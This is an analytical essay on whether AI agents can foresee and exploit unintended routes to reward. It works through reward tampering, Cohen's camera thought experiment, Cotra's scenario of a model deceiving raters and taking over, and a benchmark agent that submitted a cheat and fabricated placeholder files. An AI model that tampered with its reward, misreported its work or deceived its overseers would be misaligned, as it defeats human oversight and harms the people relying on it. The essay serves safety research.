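# Whether AI systems can predict the consequences of their actions well enough to exploit unintended routes to reward

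## Reward, planning and the prediction of effects

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. For example, a chess program that gets points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even if it loses the game. Developers use such scores to train many systems, from game-playing programs to language models that write software, and the scores rarely measure exactly what the developers want.

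Researchers disagree about how much an AI system must know about the effects of its own actions before it can exploit unintended routes to reward. Some think this knowledge comes with general competence, so a system that can carry out hard tasks can also see the shortcuts. Others think the system doesn't need it, because trial and error will turn up shortcuts that nobody, including the system, foresaw. Still others think the knowledge is scarce and hard to obtain, so a system could be excellent at its job and still predict poorly what an unusual action would do. Part of this disagreement arises because "predict" and "exploit" are used loosely. Each covers several abilities, and a system can have one of them without the others.

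### Agents, rewards and graders

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program that plays a game, a robot, or a language model that issues commands to a computer. The state is the condition the world is in at a given moment. An action moves the world from one state to the next. As it acts, the agent receives reward, a number that measures its success. The grader is whatever produces that number, and it may be a person, a program or a learned model of people's ratings. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which specifies the action it takes in each state or the probability of each action. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy so that it earns more reward.

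A software agent might maintain a warehouse's stock records by correcting them or ordering recounts of shelves. Every night, a program compares the records with readings from scales under the shelves and reports the number of mismatches. The fewer mismatches it reports, the higher the agent's reward. The designers want accurate records, but they reward the agent for a low number in the report. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. In the warehouse, the two rewards match as long as the report is accurate.

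The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent picks an action at each step and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. Many agents discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent gives weight to, is 1/(1−γ), or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent with a short horizon may pass over a shortcut whose reward comes late, even if it predicts that reward accurately.

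### Planning and trial-and-error learning

A world model is whatever an agent uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict the consequences of its possible actions. Its formal version is a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities are the agent's estimates of the world's true transition probabilities, and they may be inaccurate. An agent's "belief" here means only a probability that its world model assigns.

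Planning means choosing actions by predicting the results of several options, including ones the agent has never tried. An agent that learns by trial and error instead repeats what earned reward before, and doesn't need to understand why it works. A purely trial-and-error warehouse agent that has never touched the nightly report has no basis for predicting what would happen if it did. A planner with a decent world model can estimate the reward from doing so before it tries. Foresight is this ability to predict that an untried route will earn reward.

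Real agents often mix the two. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model from its own play and uses it to simulate many sequences of moves. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that MuZero uses the results of this search both to pick its next move and as a target for training its policy. Some behaviour that began as planning therefore becomes habit, and an observer who sees only the finished policy may find it hard to tell which of the two produced a given move.

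### Reward hacking and reward tampering

An unintended route is a course of action that earns high reward in a way the designers did not want, and reward hacking means taking such a route. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent follows the scoring rules but defeats their purpose. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but bugs or gaps in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. The first calls for changing what the agent is rewarded for and the second for repairing the environment, though the boundary is fuzzy because reward and environment together specify the task. Skalse and colleagues, as summarised in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), formally define a reward function as hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. This definition covers only the reward function and does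 not specify what any particular agent knows.

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as reward hacking that inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward, and they distinguish two varieties.

Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns information into reward. In one illustration, an agent in a small grid world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two squares hold the reward parameters for rocks and for diamonds, and stepping on either square flips its parameter between −1 and +1. At the start the parameters wrongly reward rocks, and a visit to the user's square corrects them. An agent that maximizes its observed reward will set both parameters to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

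The other variety, input tampering, corrupts the information that reaches the rule but leaves the rule unchanged. In a second version of the grid world, the agent and the grader share a view of only four squares, and reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view without changing the grid itself. Four fakes fill the view and earn the maximum reward once the agent stands by the goal. Trying to add a fifth removes them all, so an agent that plans to cheat has to know to stop at four.

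The warehouse agent could do any of these things:

- It could delete the records of awkward items, since a missing record cannot mismatch. This exploits a flaw in the scoring rule and leaves the reward process untouched, so it is reward hacking but not tampering.
- It could edit the program that counts mismatches, which is reward function tampering.
- It could keep mismatches out of the data that the program reads, which is input tampering.

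(The line is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues set tampering apart from the "gaming" of a reward function, yet they also describe input tampering as a special variety of gaming.)

Everitt and colleagues define in causal terms when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. This definition does not refer to the agent's beliefs, so it identifies routes that would increase reward but not whether the agent can make use of them. Everitt and colleagues do not commit to a view on what using a route requires. They write that advanced causal reasoning may be necessary but that other ways may exist, and they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension. By design, the analysis can only rule out instrumental goals. A diagram of causes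 and effects rules one out when no causal path runs from the agent's action through the event to the reward, but the presence of a path does not establish that the goal exists.

### What the agent has to predict

Suppose that while a recount of a shelf is under way, the warehouse system locks that shelf's record, and that the nightly program skips locked records. The agent could then face three quite different tasks of prediction:

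1. Will this action have its intended effect? The agent orders a recount of shelf 14 and predicts that the record for shelf 14 will become correct.
2. Will this plan, which the agent chose for other reasons, have a given side effect? The agent has decided on the recount anyway, and the task is to predict that the record will be locked for the next ten minutes.
3. Which action would produce a side effect that pays? The agent works out that if it starts recounts on all the worst shelves just before the nightly program runs, the program will skip them and the reported count will drop.

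A side effect is any result of an action other than the one the designers wanted when they gave the agent that action or task. A side effect is engineered if the agent causes it because it leads to reward.

The agent learns the intended effects of its actions well by practicing its job. It orders recounts all day, sees whether this corrects the records, and gets less reward when it doesn't. It also learns a fair amount about the side effects of routine plans, provided that its inputs register them. For example, each recount comes with a lock, which the agent can observe. Deliberately producing a side effect is harder, for a few separate reasons.

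One difficulty is the size of the search. An agent that already has a plan only needs to predict that plan's effects. To find a plan that earns reward, it has to choose among many, and an agent with 20 possible actions at each step has 160,000 possible sequences of four steps. An agent that understands the mechanism doesn't need to check them all, because it can reason backwards from the report to the lock to the recount, but whether AI systems have that understanding is still in question.

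The agent also has to know how the grader responds, and it learns little about this from honest work. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe the underlying ambiguity. People send a large reward to signal that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute that conclusion. In the warehouse, "reward follows the records" and "reward follows the report" fit every night of honest work equally well. The agent can form the second hypothesis, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it would then have an incentive to intervene. But an agent that suspects reward follows the report may still not know which action would change the report, or what else that action would do.

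Finally, an agent may need to predict the effects of actions it has never taken. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which disputes several arguments that AI systems that learn to imitate people could cause human extinction, distinguishes understanding the outside world from modelling how one's own actions would change it. Adding the effects of one's own actions makes a model more complex. Cohen and Hutter point out that a model used to choose actions must be able to evaluate any action under consideration, while the history of the world contains only the actions the agent took. They consider an extreme case, a subroutine inside an imitation learner whose choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation. The warehouse agent acts on its surroundings every day, so it would know the effects of some actions and not others. It would know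 a lot about recounts at noon, but perhaps nothing about forty recounts at one minute to midnight.

There is some experimental evidence that learned world models have gaps. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, MuZero's model is trained only to predict future rewards, values (the total reward to expect from a state) and policies. It is not trained to predict observations, so training does little to make it represent a feature of the game that has never affected any of the three. This may matter less than it seems to, since a variant that also learned to predict observations was slightly more accurate and behaved in much the same way.

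*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) is more directly relevant to untried routes. It tested how well MuZero's learned model could evaluate policies other than the one that had gathered its training data. The model could become increasingly inaccurate as policies moved away from that one, especially for policies not seen in training, which limits how far planning can improve on what the program already does. Planning with enough simulation still outperformed the learned policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control tasks. In the Atari game Breakout, more simulation improved the results, but planning never outperformed the learned policy alone.

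These results concern small game-playing systems from some years ago, which learned only from their own play. A language model used in the warehouse has already been trained on a great deal of text about databases, locks and scheduled jobs, and might predict what a lock does to a nightly report without having encountered a case. The MuZero experiments support the modest claim that practice at a task may not teach an agent about routes it hasn't tried. Whether an agent has that knowledge from another source will vary from agent to agent.

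### Finding, choosing and profiting

Like "predict", "exploit" has several senses that need to be separated. An agent finds an unintended route when it comes to have that route among its options, whether through reasoning or by chance. It chooses the route when it takes it instead of doing the intended work. It benefits from the route when it gets more reward than the intended work would have given. A planner may find a route but rate it too low to choose. An agent that learns by trial and error may benefit from a route it never predicted. An agent may also choose a route that gives it no reward.

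*Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents that work through a computer's command line, has two examples of an agent that chose badly. The researchers made a light check of runs on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.0, after reinforcement learning, and found two clear cases of what they call reward hacking. One task required the agent to break a cipher by a particular form of analysis. The agent imported the cipher's internal key array instead, described its own solution as cheating, and submitted it. In the other task the agent was to extract values from financial documents. It deleted the documents by accident, created placeholder files under the same names and wrote the table of invoices by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. Both runs scored 0. The second agent made an explicit forecast about its grader, and the forecast did not pay. The first had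 itself noted that the attack should work without access to the cipher's internal state, which was a reason to expect failure, and it went ahead regardless. (Under a definition that requires high reward these are attempts at reward hacking. Two cases from a light check also say nothing about how common such attempts are.)

Numbers make the gap between choosing and profiting easier to see. Suppose that the warehouse agent earns 0.9 for certain if it fixes the errors. If it interferes with the report, it earns 1.0 when the interference works and 0.2 when it fails. With a success probability of p, interference earns on average

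1.0 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p,

and this exceeds 0.9 only when p is above 0.875. The threshold is so high because the agent stands to gain 0.1 and to lose 0.7. It needs odds better than seven to one.

If the agent believes that p is 0.95 when it is actually 0.6, it estimates that interference is worth 0.96 and chooses it. It then earns 0.68 on average, less than the 0.9 it could have earned by fixing the errors. The designers lose as well, because the errors remain on the shelves whether or not the report hides them. The agent can also make the opposite mistake. If it believes that p is 0.8 when it is actually 0.95, it will fix the errors and earn 0.06 less on average than it would have by interfering, and it will look well behaved to an observer.

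The agent only needs an estimate on the same side of the threshold as the true value. If the true value is 0.99, an estimate of 0.88 is inaccurate but leads to the same choice, while a slightly lower estimate of 0.86 leads to the other one.

Long plans make the threshold harder to reach. To hide the errors by means of locks, the agent must learn which shelves mismatch, learn when the nightly program runs, start the recounts in time and keep them open until the program has finished. If every step has to work, and each does so with probability 0.97 independently of the others, the chance of success shrinks with each step:

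| Steps in the plan | Chance that all of them work | Average reward from interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.930 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.887 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.790 |

The plan exceeds the threshold with four steps but not with five. If the agent also had to close the open recounts before a supervisor noticed them, honest work would have the higher expected reward. A ten-step plan would need a success probability of about 0.987 at each step, and a twenty-step plan about 0.993.

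This result depends on the rewards assumed, so it does not show that elaborate cheating is generally a bad choice. If honest work earns h, successful interference s and failed interference f, the agent needs a success probability above (h − f)/(s − f). Had honest work earned only 0.5, the threshold would have been 0.375, and a plan of 32 steps at 0.97 each would still have cleared it. An agent that can check its progress after each step, and go back to fixing errors when something goes wrong, has a higher f and so a lower threshold. If the agent cannot do the task at all, so that honest failure and failed cheating both earn 0, the threshold is 0 and any chance of success is worth taking. This may partly explain why an agent would submit a solution that it had itself called cheating, although the two *Tmax* runs are not enough to tell.

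## The view that foresight comes with general competence

An agent can weigh interference against honest work only if it has some estimate of what interference would do. On one view, a sufficiently capable agent will have that estimate even if nobody trains it for the purpose. Hard tasks in the real world force an agent to work out how unfamiliar things respond to its actions, and the equipment that delivers its reward is one more thing in the world. An agent that can work out why a patient is depressed should also be able to work out where its own reward comes from. (There is even a proof that sufficiently general agents contain a world model, although such a model need not be accurate about everything.)

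The most detailed argument for this view is the one that Cohen and colleagues published in 2022, and it starts from a thought experiment.

### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. The number is always correct, so the example sets aside the usual worry that the score measures the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it must learn from experience how its actions affect its reward. Programmers can give a chess program the rules of chess as code, but nobody has equivalent code for the real world.

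After a while the agent has a long record of actions and rewards to explain. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen describes two hypotheses that explain it equally well:

- The reward equals the number that the box displays (the box hypothesis).
- The reward equals the number that the camera sees (the camera hypothesis).

The designers hope the agent will favour the box hypothesis, because an agent that wants a higher number on the box has to improve the world. But as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, past rewards can't support one hypothesis over the other, because both give each reward the same probability (a likelihood ratio of 1). Honest nights in the warehouse likewise could not show whether reward followed the records or the report. If the agent starts with odds of three to one for the box hypothesis,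 it will have the same odds after a year of honest work.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The reward should be 0.6 under the box hypothesis and 1 under the camera hypothesis. It will be 1, because the designers wired the equipment to give the number the camera reads as the reward. The box hypothesis then no longer fits the agent's history, and from then on the agent picks actions that raise the number the camera reads.

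This test can only go one way. Any number that reaches the agent has come through the camera, so no sheet of paper could produce a reward that matched the box and not the camera. (The agent could still refute the camera hypothesis by interfering further along, say with the wire that carries the number to the computer. It would then conclude that reward follows the wire, which is no better for the designers.)

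The designers might try to teach the agent that a sheet of paper doesn't count by staging a few such cases in training and pressing a button each time to mark the reward as invalid. Cohen answers that a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis would still fit the training, with reward equal to what the camera sees whenever nobody presses the button. Enough tricks of this kind might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen says he would be interested to see people try.

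In their summary of the paper for general readers in The Conversation, the researchers go on to describe an agent that never stops raising the probability that its camera will see a 1 forever. It can always spend more energy on guarding the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it ends up competing with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The part of the argument about foresight comes before this alarming outcome. Before tampering with anything, the agent has already formed a correct hypothesis about its grader, thought of an experiment and predicted what result each hypothesis implies.

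### The six assumptions

Cohen restates and defends the assumptions behind this argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition. He also estimates how likely each assumption is to fail, deliberately erring in the optimist's favor. The estimates are for the very advanced agents that people would run if they made no attempt to avoid the problem.

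| Assumption | Cohen's estimate that it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human. | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of such agents |
| 2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally. | 40% for at least 40% of agents; 5% for at least 90% |
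| 3. An advanced agent probably has no large initial bias against the camera hypothesis and in favour of the box hypothesis. | 25% for at least 35% of agents; 3% for at least 90% |
| 4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and costs little according to both. | 30% for at least 30% of agents; 3% for at least 90% |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. | 15% for at least 10% of agents |
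| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. | 5% for at least 1% of agents |

The assumptions about hypothesis generation, cheap experiments and rich actions are the ones that bear most directly on prediction.

Cohen supports the first of these with examples of work that seems impossible without it. An agent that treats depressed patients can hardly outperform a human therapist unless it is at least as good at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it. In the interview he imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what raises the score. Critics such as Alex Turner, who argues that reward is not the optimization target, would say that the agent can do this without making reward its goal. Cohen replies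 that when score measures success, looking for the source of success is the same as looking for the source of reward, and that an agent that has found this strategy effective in one place should at least consider it in others.

These examples are good evidence that the agent can form hypotheses about whatever its task requires it to study. They are weaker evidence that it will apply this ability to its grader, which the task may not require it to study.

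As for cheap experiments, some arithmetic shows how much depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose that the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work, that it has N steps left, and that the experiment costs it one step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can afterwards hold the number at 1 and earn 0.4 more on each of the remaining N − 1 steps. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of q, the experiment is worth running when

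q × 0.4 × (N − 1) > 0.6, that is, when q > 1.5/(N − 1).

With 5 steps left, q has to exceed 0.375. With 101 steps left it only has to exceed 0.015, and with 1,001 steps left, 0.0015. So a far-sighted agent should run the test even if it considers the camera hypothesis improbable. A short-sighted agent mostly shouldn't, and Cohen accordingly lists short horizons as a way to break this assumption. (The calculation leaves out the chance that people notice the paper and switch the agent off.)

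The calculation also assumes that the agent knows about the paper. Cohen defends the assumption by arguing that working out how much an agent must give up to run the experiment involves searching a vast space of actions. Anyone who says the agent must give up a lot is claiming that no way of giving up less exists, and that claim needs an argument. This seems right about which experiments exist. But an experiment that requires little sacrifice is no use to an agent that never thinks of it, or that wrongly predicts what it would give up. This may not matter for an agent far beyond human ability, but it matters a lot for something like MuZero, whose predictions about unfamiliar policies are unreliable.

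The assumption about rich actions has the same gap, since it is only that a scheme for securing the reward probably exists. Cohen adds in the interview that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to discover whatever schemes there are. In the essay he explains that by "sufficiently advanced" he means capable of taking over the world, and that he does not expect human-level AI to pose an existential risk, except by helping to create something more advanced. Such an agent would, almost by definition, be good at predicting the results of unusual actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) repeats the conclusion with similar limits, arguing that sufficiently capable reinforcement learners would likely recognise an incentive to intervene in their reward if their actions make this possible and several of the 2022 assumptions hold. These claims do not establish how much foresight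 comes with lesser degrees of competence.

Cohen gives an example of an agent that would probably never infer that its reward comes from a grader. A program that has only ever seen chess boards can explain its rewards with the hypothesis that the world is a chess board and winning is rewarded. The rival hypothesis has to describe the Earth, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records who won, so an agent that favors simple hypotheses would give it almost no weight. If the odds against the rival hypothesis were a billion to one, the experiment in the calculation above would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than 1.5 billion steps left. Such a program could play superb chess and still miss every route to reward that involves the grader.

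He expects cases like this to become rare. Most valuable work takes place in the real world, so an agent that does it must already model computers, cameras and people, and the camera hypothesis adds little to that model. Developers may also build agents on top of pre-trained world models. And an agent that dismisses one reasonable hypothesis without evidence probably dismisses others, which would make it worse at its job. His point about pre-training fits today's language models well.

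### Strategic awareness and the training game

Carlsmith (2021) reaches a similar view without the formalism in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He lists the relevant knowledge separately, as one of three properties of the systems that worry him. These systems have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and execute plans based on models of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that these models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

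Carlsmith offers two test questions for strategic awareness. One asks the system what extra computing power would change for it, and the other asks what would follow if it resisted being switched off. A strategically aware system could answer both about as well as people can. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as a planner on his definition but fails this test because it models only the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough for a language model to qualify either, because the model must also use its knowledge to choose its own actions. This second requirement now matters most, because a chatbot trained on human text can answer both questions sensibly, and its answers don't show whether it uses the same knowledge when it acts.

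Because Carlsmith lists strategic awareness separately, he doesn't have to claim that competence guarantees it. He says that translation and protein classification seemed not to need it, at least at 2021 levels of performance, and that specialised systems may need less of it. He expects it anyway, mainly because of developers' incentives. Strategic awareness would help with many tasks people want done, and the most efficient way to build a system for such a task might produce it even if other designs could perform the task without it.

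Strategic awareness is also rather coarse knowledge. People have written at length about what computing power, money and control over institutions can achieve, so a system could learn about these in general terms. But whether forty recounts at one minute to midnight will empty the warehouse's error report depends on the details of one database, and an agent could pass both of Carlsmith's tests and still mispredict the effect of the recounts.

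Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* gives a more concrete account of how an agent might come to understand its grader in particular. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, with human ratings as part of the reward. For simplicity, she assumes that Magma pushes for the most powerful model it can get, that this style of training is enough to produce a model that can advance science by itself, and that Magma takes only basic and obvious safety measures.

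In the story, training gives Alex a broad understanding of the world and an ability to make creative plans, both of which Magma tries to instil because they make Alex more useful. Cotra argues that Alex would probably also acquire situational awareness, by which she means the ability to reason well about being a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it and the psychology of the people who rate it. Those people make systematic errors, so on some tasks a deceptive answer earns a higher rating than an honest one. A model that understands this and has learned to maximise reward will always appear safe and helpful, and will manipulate its raters when that increases its reward. Cotra calls this playing the training game.

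Cotra assumes that Alex is generally competent and infers that it understands its raters. The inference has some support, because Alex is rated on every task it practises and so gets steady evidence about what pleases raters and what they miss. The warehouse agent from earlier, by contrast, can correct records for years without touching the nightly report. Alex's evidence is a better reason to expect foresight about flattery and concealment than about, for example, the servers that store the ratings. Cotra describes the scenario as very unlikely to happen in exactly this form, though she thinks a more realistic version would lead to much the same conclusions.

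### Rich domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, holds that an agent will nearly always have an unintended route to reward. He claims that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or may do so for all anyone knows, because most things in the world are connected to many others. Even a real game of chess offers many ways to win that aren't chess moves. A player could bribe the opponent or the referees, drug the opponent, swap the pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

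From this he concludes that people should expect difficulty listing a very intelligent system's options in advance. Arbital's page *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the standard illustration. If you could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by copying its moves. Tic-tac-toe is an exception because people can play it perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can't surprise them on the board. In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a strategy as good even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might understand a plan that used river water, but they would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. As a rough operational version of his claim, Yudkowsky suggests that any superintelligence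 with more options than a machine that reports whether theorems are provable has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable.

The richness of the world makes it likely that unintended routes to reward exist, but it is much weaker evidence that a given agent can foresee them. In one respect it makes foresight harder, because the agent has to know about each connection that opens a route. The air conditioner also illustrates this, since it was physically possible in the eleventh century, but intelligent people who wanted cool houses didn't predict it. Yudkowsky's chess player can bribe a referee because it knows that there is a referee and how money influences people. Cohen's chess program plays in the same rich world, on a computer that people could in principle tamper with, but it represents only the board.

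A surprising exploit is not good evidence of foresight. Arbital points out that a system can be less competent than a person overall and still find strategies nobody expected, because it searches options that people have trouble searching. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI algorithms fit this description.

### Knowing that people would object

An agent whose world model is good enough to predict that a sheet of paper would raise its reward can surely also predict that its designers would be appalled, so perhaps it should know not to use the paper.

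A generally competent system would probably know that people would object. In Cotra's scenario, Alex understands what its raters intend and knowingly violates that intent when doing so raises its reward. How much a predicted objection affects an agent's choice depends on how the agent scores outcomes. If an agent maximises the number its camera records, it would weigh an objection only to the extent that the objection would change that number.

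People's reactions would often greatly change how much reward an agent gets, so the objection has some merit. Cohen says in the interview that an agent which merely overwrote the memory cell holding its reward would risk people noticing and shutting it down, so this would be a poor way to get high reward for long. He doubts that his argument applies at all to an agent that cannot overcome human resistance. Such an agent would lose nearly everything if an attempt failed, so its threshold for interfering is very high. But this restraint lasts only while people can act on their objections. An agent that can predict when people would object can also predict what they would fail to notice. Cohen argues in his essay that having a person approve each action would add almost no safety against a very advanced agent, because its plan to gain power would already have to consist of actions that don't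 look suspicious. Cotra expects that if Magma punished a failed attempt to seize control, Alex would probably become more patient and calculating.

The objection succeeds for one kind of agent. Suppose the reward comes from a person who types in how satisfied she is with the world, and the agent has come to believe that her actual satisfaction determines its reward. This belief corresponds to the box hypothesis in the thought experiment. Cohen points out that such an agent would have to consider that she might not be satisfied if it took over the world to keep her satisfied. The agent would then expect her disapproval to lower its reward. But a better world model does nothing to preserve this belief. If the agent ever tests whether reward follows her satisfaction or the number that arrives at the computer, it will learn that reward follows the number.

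### Foresight with nothing to gain

One can also argue that even perfect foresight does not give an agent a reason to tamper. Whether tampering benefits the agent depends on what it maximises and over what period, and designers have some control over both.

In current-reward-function optimization, a design from Everitt and colleagues, the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the outcomes with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. In their grid world, such an agent may correctly predict that stepping on a certain square would make diamonds earn reward as well as rocks. It gains nothing by stepping there, because its current function gives diamonds no value. It will also keep collecting rocks, which the designers did not intend. And if it predicts that it will later act on whatever function it has by then, it has a reason to avoid the user's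 square, where its parameters would change and it would stop pursuing rocks.

The design does nothing by itself against input tampering. Cohen argues in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that an advanced agent of this type would still gain power to secure the observations its reward function scores highest. Everitt and colleagues have a remedy for input tampering, but Cohen considers it unworkable in general because it requires a known environment, and nobody can write an accurate model of the real world by hand. He also thinks that tampering with the reward function, which the design does prevent, is mostly not a problem for agents that plan with a world model. If the programmers supply the reward function directly, the agent has no need to model it, and an agent that doesn't model its reward function as something its actions can change won't set out to change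 it, so its lack of foresight protects the function.

A second design changes the agent's circumstances rather than its knowledge. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning by default gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in its own reward. They had earlier proposed a way to avoid this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). A computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the agent's text output, types replies and enters rewards. The agent tries to maximise only the rewards of the current episode. If anyone presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step in it has a reward of 0. Nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until its rewards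 for the episode are final. The researchers argue that the agent would therefore keep working on its task even if it became omniscient and saw how to hijack its reward.

Omniscience would help here, because an agent with imperfect knowledge might wrongly believe that tampering would increase its reward. It could suspect that its reward is whatever value the computer's memory ends up holding, not what the operator typed. It might then trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the truth, as in the case of the box and the camera. The theorems about the agent's learning don't rule out this mistake, because they guarantee accurate predictions only for what the agent or its human mentor actually does, and neither has tried the trick. Cohen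 and colleagues conclude that an agent can behave unsafely even when its causal diagram looks safe.

Their solution is to bias the agent against such hypotheses from the start. A world model in which outside events can affect the current rewards has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, which should take extra memory. So they multiply each world model's initial weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, ten extra cells cut a model's initial weight by a factor of about a thousand. They prove that from some episode onwards the agent always plans with a harmless world model, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. A world model is harmless if the episode's rewards in it don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent has caused during that episode.

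The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not harmless needs more memory than the truth does. The evidence for this is thin. On a public leaderboard of game-playing and control programs, memory use among the better-than-median entries rose with the size of the environment, but this does not show that a mistaken belief about memory cells takes more memory to store than a correct one. The agent is also theoretical and would need far too much computation to run, and Cohen doubts that many developers would bother with a sealed room unless regulation required it.

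Inside the room, the agent can still make good use of foresight, because it earns its reward by convincing the operator. Its solutions have to be correct only where the operator could spot an error. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may deceive the operator, but they don't regard this as dangerous, because people could keep adjusting the procedure until it worked. For instance, they suggest that after the agent proposes a solution, the operator could use the next episode to ask it for the best argument that the proposal will fail.

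## The view that trial and error finds unintended routes without foresight

An agent can learn to use an exploit without predicting that it will work or understanding afterwards why it worked. If the agent tries enough actions, some will earn reward in ways nobody intended, and training will make it take those actions more often.

### How training reinforces an accident

Suppose the warehouse agent orders recounts more or less at random. On one night in a thousand, it happens to have recounts open on the worst shelves when the nightly program runs. The program skips the locked records, and the agent receives a reward of 1.0 instead of the 0.9 it gets for honest work.

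A simple training rule multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by the reward it earned, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. Each round of training raises the odds of the lucky behaviour, relative to honest work, by a factor of 1.0/0.9, or about 1.11. The odds start at 1 to 999. After 66 rounds the agent interferes with the report on most nights, and after 132 rounds it works honestly on fewer than one night in a thousand. The rule uses only a record of what the agent did and what it earned, with no information about locks or the nightly program. Practical training methods are more complicated, but they also strengthen whatever preceded an unusually high reward.

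Trial and error can reinforce an unintended route only after the agent has stumbled on it at least once. If an agent picks at random from 20 possible actions and only one of the 160,000 four-step sequences earns reward, it has a 99.8% chance of finding that sequence in a million attempts. With ten steps there are about ten trillion sequences, and the agent will almost certainly not find the rewarded one in a million attempts. But trial and error can build long routes when each correct step earns a little reward. The agent can then find the steps one at a time, at about 20 tries each, so a ten-step route takes only about 200 tries.

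The clearest example of an exploit without foresight comes from hardware. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. *AI Finds A Way*, the August 2026 collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, retells the story. An evolutionary algorithm varied the connections between components on a board of programmable switches and favoured the circuits that scored best. A circuit earned points for producing any signal, matching a target frequency of 25 kilohertz and holding that frequency steadily. The researchers left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing, to force the algorithm towards an unusual design.

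One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency of its output fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver. The tracks on the board acted as an antenna for signals from nearby computers, and the circuit amplified them. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds (50 cycles at the target frequency), and over that time the amplified signal seemed stable enough.

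The circuit had too few transistors to model the computer on the next desk, and the evolutionary algorithm only compared scores. Giving points for any signal, even noise, helped a great deal because it rewarded circuits for amplifying before they amplified anything useful.

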